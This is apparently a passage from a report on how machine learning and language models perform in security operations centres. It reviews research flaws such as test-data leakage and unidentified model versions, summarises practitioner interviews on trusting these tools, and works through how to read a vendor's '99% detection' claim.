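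Five years later, *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reported a similar check of 72 papers about language models and security, published in 2023 and 2024. Three of its researchers had also worked on the earlier study, but the check used a new list of nine problems, so it extends that study without replicating it. All 72 papers had at least one problem, and the papers discussed only 15.7 per cent of the problems.

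In 47 of the 72 papers, test data had leaked, or probably had leaked, into the training data. A language model may have been trained on a public benchmark and its answers from the internet. When Evertz and colleagues added 20 per cent of the test data to a model's training data, its F1 score for finding software flaws rose by 0.08 to 0.11. A gain of that size could easily make a new method look better than an older one.

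The most common problem was failing to identify the exact model, which affected 62 papers at least in part. The name "GPT-4", for example, has referred to several versions. Given the same instructions for detecting hateful posts, one version had a recall of 82 per cent and another only 41 per cent. A SOC that buys a product built on a language model faces the same risk, although this test did not involve intrusion detection. If the vendor changes the model, the SOC needs to repeat its tests.

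### What do practitioners say they get?

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 security practitioners in 2021 and 2022. Most had used or built machine learning tools. The practitioners valued these tools for finding patterns too subtle to write as rules, and generally wanted to use them alongside rules. One researcher estimated that rules handled more than 90 per cent of detection in industry and machine learning handled the rest.

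The participants' main reason to drop a tool was false alarms. They were less concerned about missed attacks, and said that every tool misses some and that another tool might catch them. This is understandable but risky, since tools that rely on similar data may miss the same attacks. These priorities also give vendors a reason to reduce false alarms even if their products then miss more attacks, because customers see false alarms every day but rarely see missed attacks.

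Only four of the 18 participants named resistance to deliberate evasion as important in choosing a tool. More of them cared about whether a model's verdicts were right than about whether they could understand them. Researchers often assume that hard-to-understand verdicts are why practitioners reject machine learning. The participants did complain about such verdicts, and one manager compared a model's alert to a car's "check engine" light, but they also found rules hard to understand when somebody else had written them.

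The same manager estimated that even a good handwritten rule lasts 30 to 90 days, and a model perhaps 90 days to six months. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that part of a model's advantage may be that it needs less manual upkeep. Mink and colleagues didn't try to measure how common any of these views are.

Language models have since changed which tools practitioners use, but have had less effect on which tools they trust. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Participants found language models most useful for writing reports and summarising threat news. Most rejected them for detecting attacks or analysing incidents.

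Participants frequently complained that models lacked local knowledge. One manager's model kept flagging the company's backups as data theft because they were large, encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. Several participants blamed their own SOCs for not giving the model the information it needed. As participants handed over more work, they worried less about false alarms and more about attacks that people would miss by relying on the model.

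One interviewee, the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees, said the company already used a language model to triage impossible-travel alerts like the accountant's. Another SOC had built a tool to examine more than 300 emails that had got past its spam filters, and its analyst was "pleasantly surprised" by the results. These are individual accounts without measured error rates. Thurner and colleagues recruited only people who had already used language models, and the earliest interviews predate many of the models now in use.

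Analysts may check AI output more carefully than worries about overreliance suggest. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes one SOC where analysts distrusted an AI assistant's reports until screenshots let them check its searches. They changed verdicts they disagreed with and caught several errors. But the assistant had no official approval and analysts used it at their own risk, so they had good reason to be cautious. They might check less if management endorsed it.

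Surveys provide broader but vaguer evidence. Respondents to Crowley's 2026 survey were more satisfied with endpoint detection software than with any other technology. Many of these products use machine learning to recognise malware, but respondents were rating the whole product. The website Cybersensus reports that in another 2026 survey, of roughly 200 SOCs, 10 per cent said AI had delivered excellent value and 19 per cent said good value. The other 71 per cent reported "some value or none at all", which combines two very different answers.

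### How to read a claim of "99% detection"

Suppose a vendor tests its product on 1,000 attack events and 1,000 benign ones. The product flags 990 of the attack events and ten of the benign ones, so the vendor correctly reports a detection rate of 99 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

A buyer should start by asking which attacks the test included. In this example, the 1,000 events came from 20 simulated attacks:

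| Type of attack | Attacks | Events | Events flagged | Attacks detected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Scanning and password guessing | 10 | 980 | 980 | 10 |
| Use of stolen accounts | 10 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 1,000 | 990 | 15 |

The product detected 99 per cent of events but only 75 per cent of attacks. It detected five of the ten attacks that used stolen accounts, and with so few attacks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that detection rate runs from about 19 to 81 per cent. If the buyer already has rules that catch scanning and password guessing, only the result for stolen accounts matters.

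The share of alerts that are real also depends on the base rate, the proportion of events that belong to attacks. Half of the test events were attacks, and 99 per cent of the product's alerts were real. If the buyer's network produces a million events a day and ten belong to attacks, the same false positive rate would lead to about 10,000 false alarms, and roughly one alert in 1,000 would be real.

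The six-analyst team in the earlier example can investigate 216 alerts a day, so it would have to raise the threshold until the false positive rate was about 0.02 per cent. The vendor's test included too few benign events to measure the product's performance at that rate. Even if the product flagged none of the 1,000, the buyer could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate was below 0.3 per cent. Showing that it was below 0.02 per cent would require about 15,000 benign events without a false alarm. The buyer should ask the vendor for recall at the higher threshold, or run the product on its own logs for a few weeks and count the alerts.

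The buyer also needs the date of the latest test and results on attacks from after the training period, because splitting the data randomly into training and test sets would inflate the results.

Finally, the result depends on how events were labelled as attacks. In this example the vendor staged the attacks, so the labels are reliable but the attacks may be unrealistic. If the labels had come from an older detection product, any attack it missed would have counted as benign. Suppose the older product catches 60 per cent of real attacks, and the new one detects 99 per cent of those and none of the others. The new product's measured recall would be 99 per cent, but its true recall would be about 59 per cent.

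A more informative claim would be: "Between March and May 2026, at a company with 5,000 employees, the product detected 12 of 20 attacks staged by an outside team and raised 150 alerts a day. Its training data ended in February." The buyer can compare that detection rate with what the existing rules catch and work out whether the analysts have time for the alerts, even though 12 out of 20 sounds much worse than 99 per cent.
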